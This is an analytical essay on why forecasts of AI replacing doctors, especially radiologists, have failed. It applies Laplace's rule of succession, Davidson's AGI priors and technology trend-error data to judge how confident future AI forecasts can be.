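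IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease, is one of the few tools approved for autonomous use. It can be used only on adults not already diagnosed with the disease, and it needs two photographs of sufficient resolution. If glare or a small pupil spoils the image, it has to stop and refer the patient to a specialist.

Even an approved device may not be reimbursed or insured if it works without a doctor. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Medicare and Medicaid, a similar programme for people on low incomes, reimburse a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. Malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses that software makes on its own, because a fault in a program could harm many patients before anyone noticed. The maker of IDx-DR addressed this insurance problem by promising to compensate clinics for errors if they use the device as the label prescribes.

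These rules explain why AI did not replace radiologists in reading scans, but not why so many radiologists made little use of it, since they were free to use assistive tools. Only 48% of radiologists used AI at all, according to a 2024 estimate. In a 2025 survey of people who had begun piloting or deploying AI in radiology, only 19% reported a high degree of success. If the tools had saved a lot of time, one would expect more enthusiasm, regardless of who was legally required to sign off.

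### How much of the job is reading scans?

The figure most often cited against Hinton is that radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images. It comes from a 2012 study of 14 radiologists at three Canadian hospitals. The radiologists spent the rest of their time on tasks such as supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors and teaching.

A reader of Works in Progress objected that the 36% figure is misleading. Much of the remaining time went to teaching and to interventional procedures, in which the doctor uses images to guide instruments inside the body, and many radiologists do neither. The study also counted meals and personal time as part of the working day. The reader argued that the kind of radiologist Hinton had in mind probably spends most of their time reading images.

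Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, gives some support to this objection. He averaged the Canadian study with a study of a single trainee specialist and got 66.7% for performing and interpreting studies. That category includes procedures, so the figure overstates reading's share, while 36% may understate it. Both studies were short and skewed towards teaching hospitals, so Langlotz also tried 80%.

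Even at the low figure, where reading takes 36% of radiologists' time, hospitals could do the same work with about a third fewer radiologists if AI did all the reading. At 66.7%, they could do it with two-thirds fewer. The other tasks would keep the profession from disappearing, but it would still shrink unless those tasks expanded or people had more scans.

Hinton said in an interview for Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026) that he had based his view of the profession on a former student. The student, who "didn't particularly like people", had become a radiologist and only interpreted scans.

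### More scans

When a service becomes faster or cheaper, people may use so much more of it that the total work increases. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Something similar happened in radiology in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year.

After departments went digital, the median time to report an X-ray fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients discharged from emergency departments. From 2000 to 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%, and no radiologists lost their jobs over the switch, according to Works in Progress.

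Demand for radiology kept growing after Hinton's forecast, and caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The Jevons paradox can explain only a small part of this growth, because AI had not yet made reading much faster for most radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez also mentions an ageing population and wider health insurance, which would have increased demand even without AI.

It is unclear whether demand could absorb a large gain in speed over the next few years. Langlotz estimated how 15 uses of AI would affect each of a radiologist's tasks. He projects that within five years AI could reduce the hours radiologists need by 33%, with a range of 14% to 49%. Most of the projected saving comes from software that drafts reports and from letting AI clear normal X-rays and mammograms without a radiologist. He often found no published measurements and used his own judgement instead.

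Langlotz expects growth in scanning to more than offset the reduction, but his own figures make that doubtful. If each scan takes 33% less time, the number of scans must rise by 49% to keep total hours the same. He writes that the number of CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled in the past decade. At that rate, scans would grow by about 41% in five years, and total hours would fall by about 5%. If scans grew only at the rate implied by the 25% rise in caseloads, hours would fall by about a fifth.

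Langlotz has two better reasons for expecting few job losses. Hospitals are already short of radiologists, so a fall in hours might only clear the backlog. He also considers his estimate the upper end of the likely effect, because many hospitals will not adopt every tool.

### Hinton's corrections

In a May 2025 email to the New York Times, Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had not made clear that he meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (New Savanna's *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025)). He now expected a "combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to interpret most medical images, which would make radiologists much more efficient (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*).

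Saying the forecast was only about image analysis narrows it after the fact. A forecast that limited would not have justified advising anyone to stop training radiologists, because they also do much other work.

In June 2026 he went further and called it "a bad prediction". His reasons were that demand for scans is elastic and that he had not known enough about what radiologists do. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted in a few tricky cases, but he said he did not know whether there would be more radiologists or fewer.

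He has also moved the date. In 2023, according to The New Republic, he predicted that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, which means between 2033 and 2038. That is a longer wait than the five years he gave in his original forecast, seven years earlier. The new dates can at least be checked, unlike "in the end", but the article objects that such predictions can always be updated, however often they fail.

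### Was the forecast only early?

Mitchell Katz runs New York's public hospital system, the largest in the United States. On a panel of hospital executives on 25 March 2026, he said that hospitals could "replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they took on the regulatory challenge (Radiology Business, *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*). But he proposed only that AI do the first read of breast screenings and that radiologists check the scans it flagged as abnormal.

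Another executive, David Lubarsky of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, said that his system's AI was better than people at this. He said that for women not at high risk, a negative result was wrong only about three times in 10,000. But breast cancer is rare among women at screening. If 50 in 10,000 had it, software that called every scan normal would be wrong only 50 times in 10,000 while finding no cancers. Three errors instead of 50 would mean finding about 94% of the cancers, which would be very good, but the figure doesn't include how many healthy women the software would flag.

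Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, said any attempt at AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". Doctors Council (2026), which represents physicians in Katz's hospitals, said technology should strengthen their judgement, not replace it.

According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health services, replied that radiologists' labour makes up less than 1% of his system's $9.2 billion budget, or under $92 million. He said the system faces a projected annual gap of $1.2 billion within four years. Replacing every radiologist would barely reduce the gap. He also thought the technology was not ready and that lawyers, legislators and lobbyists would resist any change in the rules.

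Brunner's budget argument shows that hospitals have less to gain than Katz implied, though a manager may still want to save $92 million. It has no bearing on whether AI can do the job. Neither side cited a trial in which software alone cleared normal mammograms. In the Swedish MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every scan, so its results support having radiologists do less of the reading, but they don't support Katz's plan. Suhail's certainty that patients would die at once is no better supported than Hinton's certainty in 2016. Each side also has money or jobs at stake.

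Katz's statement supports the view that Hinton was early. In 2016 no large hospital system could plausibly have proposed AI-only first reads, but ten years later the head of the largest public hospital system proposed them. Still, being early is a serious mistake in a forecast that people use to choose a career. A doctor who took Hinton's advice in 2016 would have given up several years of well-paid work in a specialty that was still in demand in November 2026, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026).

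### The canary that barely breathed the gas

People had called radiologists the canary in the coal mine because they expected AI to harm that profession first. Since radiologists are thriving, Gans thinks we should be more confident that AI will not displace workers elsewhere. He considers their success stronger evidence than a decline would have been, because a decline could have had causes other than AI.

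For most of the decade, AI did little of radiologists' scan reading, and about half of radiologists were not using it even in 2024. Their employment figures therefore show what happens when AI does well in tests but hospitals adopt it slowly and piecemeal. AI does not yet read most scans, so the figures can't show how that would affect employment.

Those figures are also weak evidence about what AI can do. If AI had read every scan perfectly since 2021, Medicare would still have required a physician's final read, and hospitals would still have advertised for radiologists.

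The accuracy tests show that Hinton misjudged the scope of AI's capability more than the speed of its progress. AI matched radiologists on pneumonia within about a year of his talk, well ahead of his deadline. He treated this kind of success as a step towards reading scans in general, but each further condition needed its own labelled images and tests, and a model covering over a hundred conditions did not arrive until 2026. Extrapolating from a narrow test also requires a measure of progress on the wider task, which nobody had for radiology in 2016.

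## Does past failure make success less likely now?

Hinton's forecast about radiologists joined a list of failed forecasts that goes back to IBM's medical symposium of 1959. A sceptic can argue that in every period, well-informed people gave plausible reasons why computers would soon take over much of a doctor's diagnostic work, and the doctors who ignored them turned out to be right. Those reasons sounded as good then as today's do now, so the sceptic concludes that plausible reasons should not raise anyone's confidence much and that the last 67 years are the best guide to the next ten. The sceptic can hold this view without claiming that computers will never diagnose patients.

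Researchers in the field have taken this seriously. In 1987, *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* called doctors' scepticism understandable but argued that the reasons for the failures gave grounds for hope. To judge between scepticism and hope, we need to know how much a run of failures should lower the chance of success.

### The rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and assumes that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first trial.

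The rule works for failures too. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of p, this comes to 1/(n + 1). In the same way, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next m trials all fail, given that n already have. The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is therefore

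P = 1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m/(n + m + 1)

If success means that computers take over a physician's general diagnostic work, and each year since 1959 counts as a trial, there have been 67 failures in a row. Given only that record, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success in the next ten years at 10/78, or about 13%. That is far below what enthusiasts claim, but far above zero.

Counting trials in months instead of years barely changes the result, since 120/925 is also 13%. As the trials get shorter, the formula approaches y/(a + y), which Scott Alexander used to estimate a 22% chance that the AI trend would end within two years. The formula can be applied to a run of failures or a run of growth, so sceptics and enthusiasts can both use it.

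However, the rule leaves out how good the systems are. In 1987, after 28 failures, it gave a 26% chance of success within ten years. By this count, computers were twice as likely to take over diagnosis in the decade after 1987 as in the decade after 2026, even though the programs of 1987 could barely follow an illness over time.

### How likely was success at the start?

Davidson (2021) applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counted 64 years without success from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth launched the field, to 2020. The rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

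Davidson rejected that figure as too high. Before any trials have taken place, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. These early figures also depend on the arbitrary choice of trial length. The chance of success in the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials.

His remedy was to replace the 50% with a lower "first-trial probability", written 1/N. In the simplest version of his model, the formula becomes

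P = m/(N + n + m − 1)

which is Laplace's rule when N is 2. A first-trial probability of 1/N also implies even odds of success within the first N − 1 trials, which makes it easier to choose a sensible value. For example, a person who in 1959 gave even odds of computers taking over diagnosis by 2000 should set N at 42. After 67 failures, that person's chance for the next ten years is 8.5%.

The table applies the formula to the medical example.

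| First-trial probability | Chance of success in ten years, judged in 1959 | Chance of success in ten years, judged in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 13% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.9% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.7% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Past failures greatly lower the estimate of someone who expected quick success, but barely change the estimate of someone who expected a long wait. In the fourth row, 67 years of failure lower the estimate by only half a percentage point. Someone who now gives a 1% chance is pessimistic almost entirely because of what they believed before anyone tried.

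Davidson reached the same conclusion about AGI. He thought a probability below about 5% by 2036 would have to come mainly from expecting, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. His preferred first-trial probability, from a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, was 1/300, which gave about a 4% chance by 2036. He based it on several comparisons, all of which he called weak. One was with famous mathematical conjectures, which each have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year.

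### Years, researchers or compute

A calendar year is an odd unit of effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960, and with far better machines. Davidson therefore also defined trials in two other ways.

One definition of a trial was a 1% increase in the total years researchers had spent on AI. He assumed that this total was growing by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. At those rates, one year of AI research contains as many trials as two and a half years in a typical field. This multiplies the number of both past failures and future chances by two and a half, and raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

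The other kind of trial was a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest AI system so far. His central estimate was 15%, mainly because the price of compute was falling and spending on it was rising, both quickly, which implied many trials by 2036. The estimate was also higher because he gave half the weight to a later start date for these trials. He arrived at 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%, after combining all three kinds of trial and allowing a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible.

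Training compute has probably grown faster than he allowed for. Even his aggressive assumption, a $100 billion training run by 2036, implies that compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2020. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

Purely as an illustration, the medical example can also measure trials by compute, counting each tenfold increase in the largest training run as one trial. Davidson assumed that the first run used as much compute as a dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of compute had fallen by a factor of 100 billion, and GPT-3, the largest system he considered, had cost around $4.6 million to train. Together, the lower price and higher spending amount to about 17.7 tenfold increases. If compute has since grown 4.5-fold a year, there have been almost four more, so n is about 21.6.

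Another ten years at that rate would bring 6.5 more trials. Laplace's rule then gives a 22% chance of success (6.5/29.1), compared with 13% when the trials are calendar years. If compute instead doubles each year, the next decade would bring three trials and the chance would fall to 12%. At the faster rate, a lower first-trial probability of one in ten gives 18%.

Counting by compute instead of calendar years gives the present decade more weight for its greater effort. But it assumes that a lack of compute has held medical AI back, and a larger training run does not change who may sign a diagnosis.

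### When did the trials begin?

People have arguably tried to automate their work since the beginning of civilisation, so the trials could start in 5000 BC. If every year since then counted equally, Davidson's estimate for AGI would fall to about 0.2%, whatever the first-trial probability. But he gave ancient years less weight because they saw much less technological progress than modern ones. The millennia before 1956 then amounted to between 139 and 220 modern years, depending on whether he weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress. With his preferred first-trial probability, the estimate fell only from 4.2% to about 3%.

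Starting later raises the estimate. One could start in 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, and argue that earlier attempts were bound to fail. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, this raises the estimate from 12% to 19%. With 1/300, it makes little difference, because the earlier failures had hardly lowered the estimate.

The chance of success by a fixed date also falls as less time remains. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. In his calendar-year model, almost all of the fall comes from having 11 years left instead of 16, and the five extra years of failure account for less than a tenth of a percentage point.

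### Objections to the model

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, describes the report's model as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, attempts that each either succeed or fail. A reader who commented on the guide at LessWrong thought this made the framework useless, because research has no clear "first trial" and nobody can sensibly give one a probability.

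The objection is right about research, but it weakens the results less than it seems to. The formula can be read without any trials, as a description of our uncertainty about how much time or compute AGI might need. Davidson argued that other reasonable distributions for that amount would change his answer by less than a factor of two. The main weakness is the choice of N, because we have no data that would determine it.

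AGI may also need several breakthroughs, so treating it as one event could make it look too easy. Davidson tested a model in which researchers must achieve a number of independent goals. When he kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% with one goal to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The estimate rises because success in the early years becomes very unlikely, which leaves more of the probability for later years. This result depends on not knowing how many goals researchers have already achieved. Someone who knew that most remained would have good reason to lower the estimate.

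One of the report's academic reviewers disliked expressing so much uncertainty as a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias may both be given a 50% chance of heads, but one should be much readier to revise the estimate for the unknown coin. The reviewer also suspected that ten clever people would think of factors that Davidson had missed. *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) begins with a complaint about presentation, contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout and force readers to dig for them.

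The model's most important limit is that Davidson deliberately excluded all evidence about what AI systems can do, including how fast they are improving. He meant the result as a starting point to be adjusted using such evidence. Medicine now has plenty of it, from exam scores to randomised trials, so neither 13% nor 22% should be anyone's final estimate.

### What each failure was worth

Counting trials treats all failures alike. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, allows some failures to count more than others. Suppose that there are two hypotheses about computers taking over general diagnosis. Under "possible", it can succeed once the systems are capable enough. Under "impossible", it cannot succeed however capable they become. Then

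odds of "possible" after the failures = odds before × (chance of the failures if "possible") / (chance of the failures if "impossible")

If success is impossible, every attempt will fail, so the denominator is 1. For example, the starting odds might be even, with four failures so far.

How much four failures lower the probability that success is possible depends on how likely each attempt was to fail even if success was possible. If that chance was 95%, the chance of all four failing is 0.95⁴, or 0.81. The odds that success is possible fall from 1 to 0.81, and the probability falls from 50% to 45%. If each attempt was only 50% likely to fail, the chance of four failures is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, and the probability falls from 50% to 6%.

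Davidson's calculations for AGI show the same pattern. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. If their first-trial probability was 1/300, the failures up to 2020 raise the chance that AGI is impossible to only 23%. If they had expected a 1/10 chance of success in the first year, the same failures raise it to 67%. Davidson took this as a reason to distrust such high first-trial probabilities.

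An IBM 704 was almost certain to fail at general diagnosis whether or not a much better machine could succeed, so its failure is very weak evidence about today's models. The failures of stronger systems are more informative. If a model that answers 96% of exam questions correctly, asks patients sensible questions and reads their scans still could not diagnose ordinary patients, that would count heavily against the hypothesis that success is possible.

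The chance of failure should be the one a person would have given beforehand, because hindsight can make a failed attempt look as if it never had a chance. People who believed the forecasts would not have put the chance of failure at 95%. William Schwartz, for example, wrote only "probably" in his 1970 forecast. If a believer took that to mean a 70% chance of success by 2000, the failure had a 30% chance under "possible". That one miss should have lowered the believer's probability of "possible" from 50% to 23%.

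Multiplying the four chances also assumes that the attempts failed independently. If one shared weakness, such as slow computers, caused all four failures, the later ones add little evidence. In the extreme case, if one failure guaranteed the other three, four failures at 50% count as one and leave the probability of "possible" at 33% instead of 6%.

### Which causes of failure persist?

*Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* blamed the early failures on the methods used, from flow charts to disease profiles. If that explanation is complete, better methods remove the obstacle, and the old failures are weak evidence about how the new systems will perform.

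But the article's explanation left out hospitals, law and money. Conditions in hospitals and clinics also caused failures, including those of the computer system at Massachusetts General Hospital and the early mammogram software. Medicare requires a physician to do the final read of a scan, however good the model is.

Failures of this kind carry over to new systems, because greater capability does not remove their causes. Suppose two of four failures were caused by weak machines and two by problems in clinics, and that if success is possible, each of the first two was 95% likely and each of the other two 50% likely. The probability of "possible" then falls from 50% to 18%. Here "possible" must mean that hospitals can put a capable system into ordinary use. For the narrower claim that a machine can diagnose as well as a doctor, the two clinical failures may hardly count at all.

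The causes of failure in clinics are not permanent either. Newer mammogram software did well in Sweden's MASAI trial, where radiologists also used it differently than before. The trial covered only one country's screening programme, but it shows that an application with a poor record in clinics can later succeed there. Legislators can also change payment rules, but predicting that they will do so within ten years requires evidence about politics and hospitals, which a graph of AI capability doesn't provide.

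### Which past cases belong in the record?

All of these calculations depend on which cases go into the reference class. This choice is a problem wherever people turn frequencies into probabilities. Biedermann (2019) raises it in forensic science, against a proposal to give every member of a suspect population the same initial probability of having left a trace at a crime scene. People would first have to agree on the population. Each person would start at 1% if the population is the 100 people in a building, but at 0.001% if it is the 100,000 people in a city.

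At least three reference classes are defensible for medical AI. Forecasts made since 1959 about computers and doctors concern the right task, but most were about machines that have little in common with today's. Deep learning since 2012 involves the right technology but has a short record. Ambitious technologies in general form a much larger class, but most of them have nothing to do with diagnosis.

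| Reference class | How it is used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computers in diagnosis since 1959 | 67 failed years, Laplace's rule | 13% in ten years |
| Deep learning since 2012 | 14 failed years, Laplace's rule | 40% in ten years |
| Successful ambitious research projects | Davidson's 11 examples took a median of 75 years | Half would have succeeded by 2034, counting from 1959 |

The last row is the most favorable but the least reliable, because Davidson's examples are all successes. He warned that choosing them this way introduces a bias. Including abandoned projects would make success look rarer and slower. Comparisons with medical technologies such as antibiotics have the same problem, because people remember the ones that worked.

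Choosing to start the reference class in 2012 instead of 1959 changes the estimate threefold, without any evidence about medical systems. This lets people choose the class that supports what they already expect. Someone who expects success can start in 2012 because deep learning was new then, while someone who expects failure can start in 1959 because similar promises had been made since that time.

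Starting the count in 2012 also helps the optimist, because it excludes all earlier evidence against success and leaves only 14 years, too few for a lack of success to be very surprising. Even within deep learning, the record depends on what one counts. Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed, but within two years of it, networks had succeeded several times at detecting single diseases in images.

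Two tests of a reference class are whether someone would have picked it without knowing how its cases turned out, and whether those cases share the cause that matters. Deep learning is a sensible class for judging whether a model can learn to recognise disease, because all the cases use the same basic method. Computer-aided mammography is more relevant to whether a hospital will trust software to work alone, a question for which deep learning is a poor class, even though early versions of computer-aided mammography used a different technology.

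Using several classes also makes the estimate less dependent on any one choice. Davidson gave each a weight, then reduced the weight on any assumption that had made past failure unlikely. For example, he gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. After 64 years of failure, the weight on 1/10 had fallen from a third to about 7%, and the combined estimate for 2036 had fallen from 9.5% to 5.4%. The initial weights are still a matter of judgement, but other people can see them and substitute their own.

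### Failed forecasts and failed attempts

A failed attempt is evidence about how hard a problem is, while a failed forecast is mainly evidence that the forecaster was a poor judge. When INTERNIST-1 confused causes with effects, its developers learned something about how hard diagnosis is. But if an enthusiast's predicted date passes and nobody has made a serious attempt, we learn almost nothing about whether an attempt would have worked.

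A forecaster's poor record should make us give their next prediction less weight, not believe the opposite. Suppose other evidence gives a 20% chance that AI will take over general diagnosis within ten years, and experts predict success in 90% of cases where it is coming and 60% of cases where it is not. Their prediction of success then raises the probability to 27%. If it turns out that they predict success 90% of the time whether or not it is coming, the probability goes back to 20%. It would fall below 20% only if experts were more likely to predict success when it was not coming than when it was.

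So the sceptic is right that experts' confidence should not impress us much, at least where their predecessors were confident and wrong. But Schwartz's excessive optimism in 1970 doesn't cast doubt on the finding that a model answers more medical questions correctly than its predecessor, because that finding is a measurement rather than a prediction. Past overconfidence is a reason to be careful about what people infer from such measurements, such as Hinton's inference that AI would replace radiologists because it could read certain images.

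### "This time is different"

People usually respond to a record of failure by saying that something has changed. That may be true, but people have said it throughout the record. Researchers had reason to say it when they turned from mathematical methods to imitating experts, and again when they turned to models of cause and effect. Each time they had correctly identified a weakness in the old method, but the new one had weaknesses of its own.

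If a forecaster can always blame a failure on the old method and exempt the new one, no failure can count against the forecast, so it gives no guidance about what to expect. But refusing to accept that anything has changed is no better. Someone who reasoned that way about chess would have correctly predicted for decades that computers would not beat the world champion, and would then have failed to predict Deep Blue's victory in 1997.

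A claim that this time is different deserves weight if its proponents can identify what caused earlier failures and give evidence that the cause is gone. Current models partly meet this standard. INTERNIST-1 needed people to translate a patient's story into its vocabulary, whereas language models can use the story in ordinary words and have done well on difficult published cases. There is much less evidence that the obstacles in hospitals are gone.

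A forecaster can also say in advance what would count as failure. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set concrete triggers for reconsidering their plans. For example, planners who assumed a long wait for AGI should revise that assumption if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or substantially automate more than half of AI research. Recent models can reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week, so the first trigger may not be far off.

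Both of those examples would count against people who expect slow progress. People who expect fast progress need triggers as well. In medicine, one trigger could be the absence, by the end of 2031, of a randomised trial at several hospitals in which software working alone diagnoses ordinary, unselected patients as accurately as doctors. Suppose a forecaster gives such a result a 90% chance of arriving by then if AI is on course to take over general diagnosis by 2036, and a 30% chance if it is not. If the result does not arrive, the forecaster's odds that AI is on course should fall to a seventh of what they were, which would lower a starting probability of 50% to 12.5%.

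Stating the figures in 2026 prevents the forecaster from deciding in 2032 that the failure was 95% likely all along. Sceptics also need to commit in advance. Someone who says that AI will never take over general diagnosis should be able to name a trial result that would change their mind, and should not respond to that result by redefining diagnosis as whatever the software still cannot do.

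## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been, and how confident should the next one be?

People can score a forecast written down in advance once its outcome is known. AI has few of these resolved forecasts, which Sarma and colleagues count among the field's main weaknesses. Other technologies have longer forecasting records, which show how far a trend can drift in ten years.

### Trend extrapolation on 53 technologies

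Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose improvement was statistically significant. For each point in the past, they forecast later costs by extending the trend of the previous five yearly changes, using no later data. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

Their basic model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

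y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with a typical size of K. Each year starts from wherever last year's shock left the cost. Someone who instead fits a straight line to the logarithms treats a bad year as a passing departure and expects the cost to return to the line. On average, the random walk forecast better, especially a few years ahead.

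The forecast goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, and the forecaster has estimated μ from only m past changes, so a small mistake in it grows with every year ahead. For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from new shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimate of μ. The fraction in front allows for estimating K as well. With ten yearly changes and a forecast ten years ahead, τ and τ²/m both equal 10 and the fraction is 9/7, which gives 25.7. The square root is 5.1, so the typical forecast error is about five times a typical yearly shock.

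Real errors were larger because shocks in neighbouring years tended to be in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond had to add a correlation between these shocks to match the errors they observed, and this raises the typical error from 5.1 to about 6.7 times K. The table applies the higher figure to their estimates of μ and K for four technologies.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Forecast fall over ten years | Typical error |
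|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 10% | 2.7-fold | factor of 2.7 |
| Transistors | 39% | 148-fold | factor of 5 |
| Hard disk drives | 44% | 330-fold | factor of 9 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 4,400-fold | factor of 270 |

A forecaster who expects transistors to become 148 times cheaper should not be surprised if they become 30 to 750 times cheaper. For DNA sequencing, the equivalent range is 17 to more than a million times cheaper.

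Faster technologies were less predictable. On average, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in the logarithm of cost. Putting this into the formula gives a rule of thumb. When ten years of data are used to forecast the next ten, the typical error for a fast-improving technology is about half the expected gain, counted in doublings. If the forecast is ten doublings, the typical error is five in either direction, and a 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 20.

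Nobody knows whether AI capability follows the same relation as unit costs. METR's seven-month doubling time implies 17 doublings in ten years. If the relation holds, the typical error would be nine doublings, so a milestone that the trend puts ten years away could arrive in under seven years or take more than twenty.

METR's series also covers only seven years, which raises the typical error to about eight times K. The faster trend since 2024 has only two yearly changes, too few for the formula, which requires more than three. Farmer and Lafond found that errors shrank as they used more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested. That favours the long-run trend over the recent faster one, unless a forecaster can identify a lasting change.

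Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied, though fewer technologies had records long enough to test this. These results are encouraging for people who extrapolate, but the choice of technologies probably made them look better. Farmer and Lafond judged improvement on each full series, including the years they later used to test the forecasts, so a technology that stalled halfway was more likely to be among the 13 they dropped.

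Using a different variable to make the forecast doesn't provide much of an independent check either. Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production instead of the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that their errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. Forecasts of AI progress based on training compute may fail in the same way as those based on the date, so agreement between them is weaker support than it looks.

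### Dates for human-level AI

The oldest AI forecasts predict when machines will match humans' general abilities. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered 95 such forecasts for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Experts and non-experts alike most often put such machines 15 to 25 years away. The experts disagreed considerably, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from older predictions that had already failed.

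That record is poor, but the only errors it can show so far are predictions that were too early, because human-level AI has not arrived. A 1990 prediction that it would take 200 years may turn out to be just as wrong, but we can't know that yet.

More recently, the forecast dates for advanced AI have moved much closer. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The two descriptions are close in meaning, but their median dates are 69 years apart. Rewording a question without changing its definition can also shift answers by 10 to 15 years. O'Neill and colleagues note a similar move on the forecasting platform Metaculus, where the median date for a first general AI system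 was 2062 in 2020 and 2032 in April 2026.

A forecaster whose median date moves by decades within a few years cannot have had good reason for a narrow range at the start, and should not assume that the current median is final. The revision does not prove that the earlier date was wrong.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is easier to score because it included figures for specific months. In early 2026, its authors graded the first year and found that measured progress had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, although most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, a development two years away in the scenario would take about three. The scenario was too fast, but it was much more accurate than a forecast of little change would have been.

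### Benchmark forecasts that were too slow

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reviews a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, began in 2021. He paid forecasters to predict the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June 2022. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best score on it was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by the deadline and a little over 50% by 2025. The best score by the deadline was 50.3%.

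That score appeared on the day of the deadline. If it had appeared a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high instead of too low. Even so, the forecasters underestimated how large a jump was possible.

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following year. The result on MATH, 69.6%, was close to the middle of his range, as was the result on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams. He had listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompting, and had expected only some of them to arrive, but most did. He calls his reasoning good but not great, and two benchmarks are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

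Less formal expectations also underestimated the pace of progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a survey from mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, in which machine-learning experts thought AI was still years from writing a high-school history essay.

The largest test so far brought together 169 people in 2022, some of them subject experts and others "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives results for the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted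 as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

Across the Olympiad and three benchmarks, superforecasters assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts assigned them 24.6%. If the four outcomes had been unrelated, the probability of all four would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and one in 500 by the experts'. The results were less surprising than that, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all four, so people who underestimated that improvement underestimated all four results.

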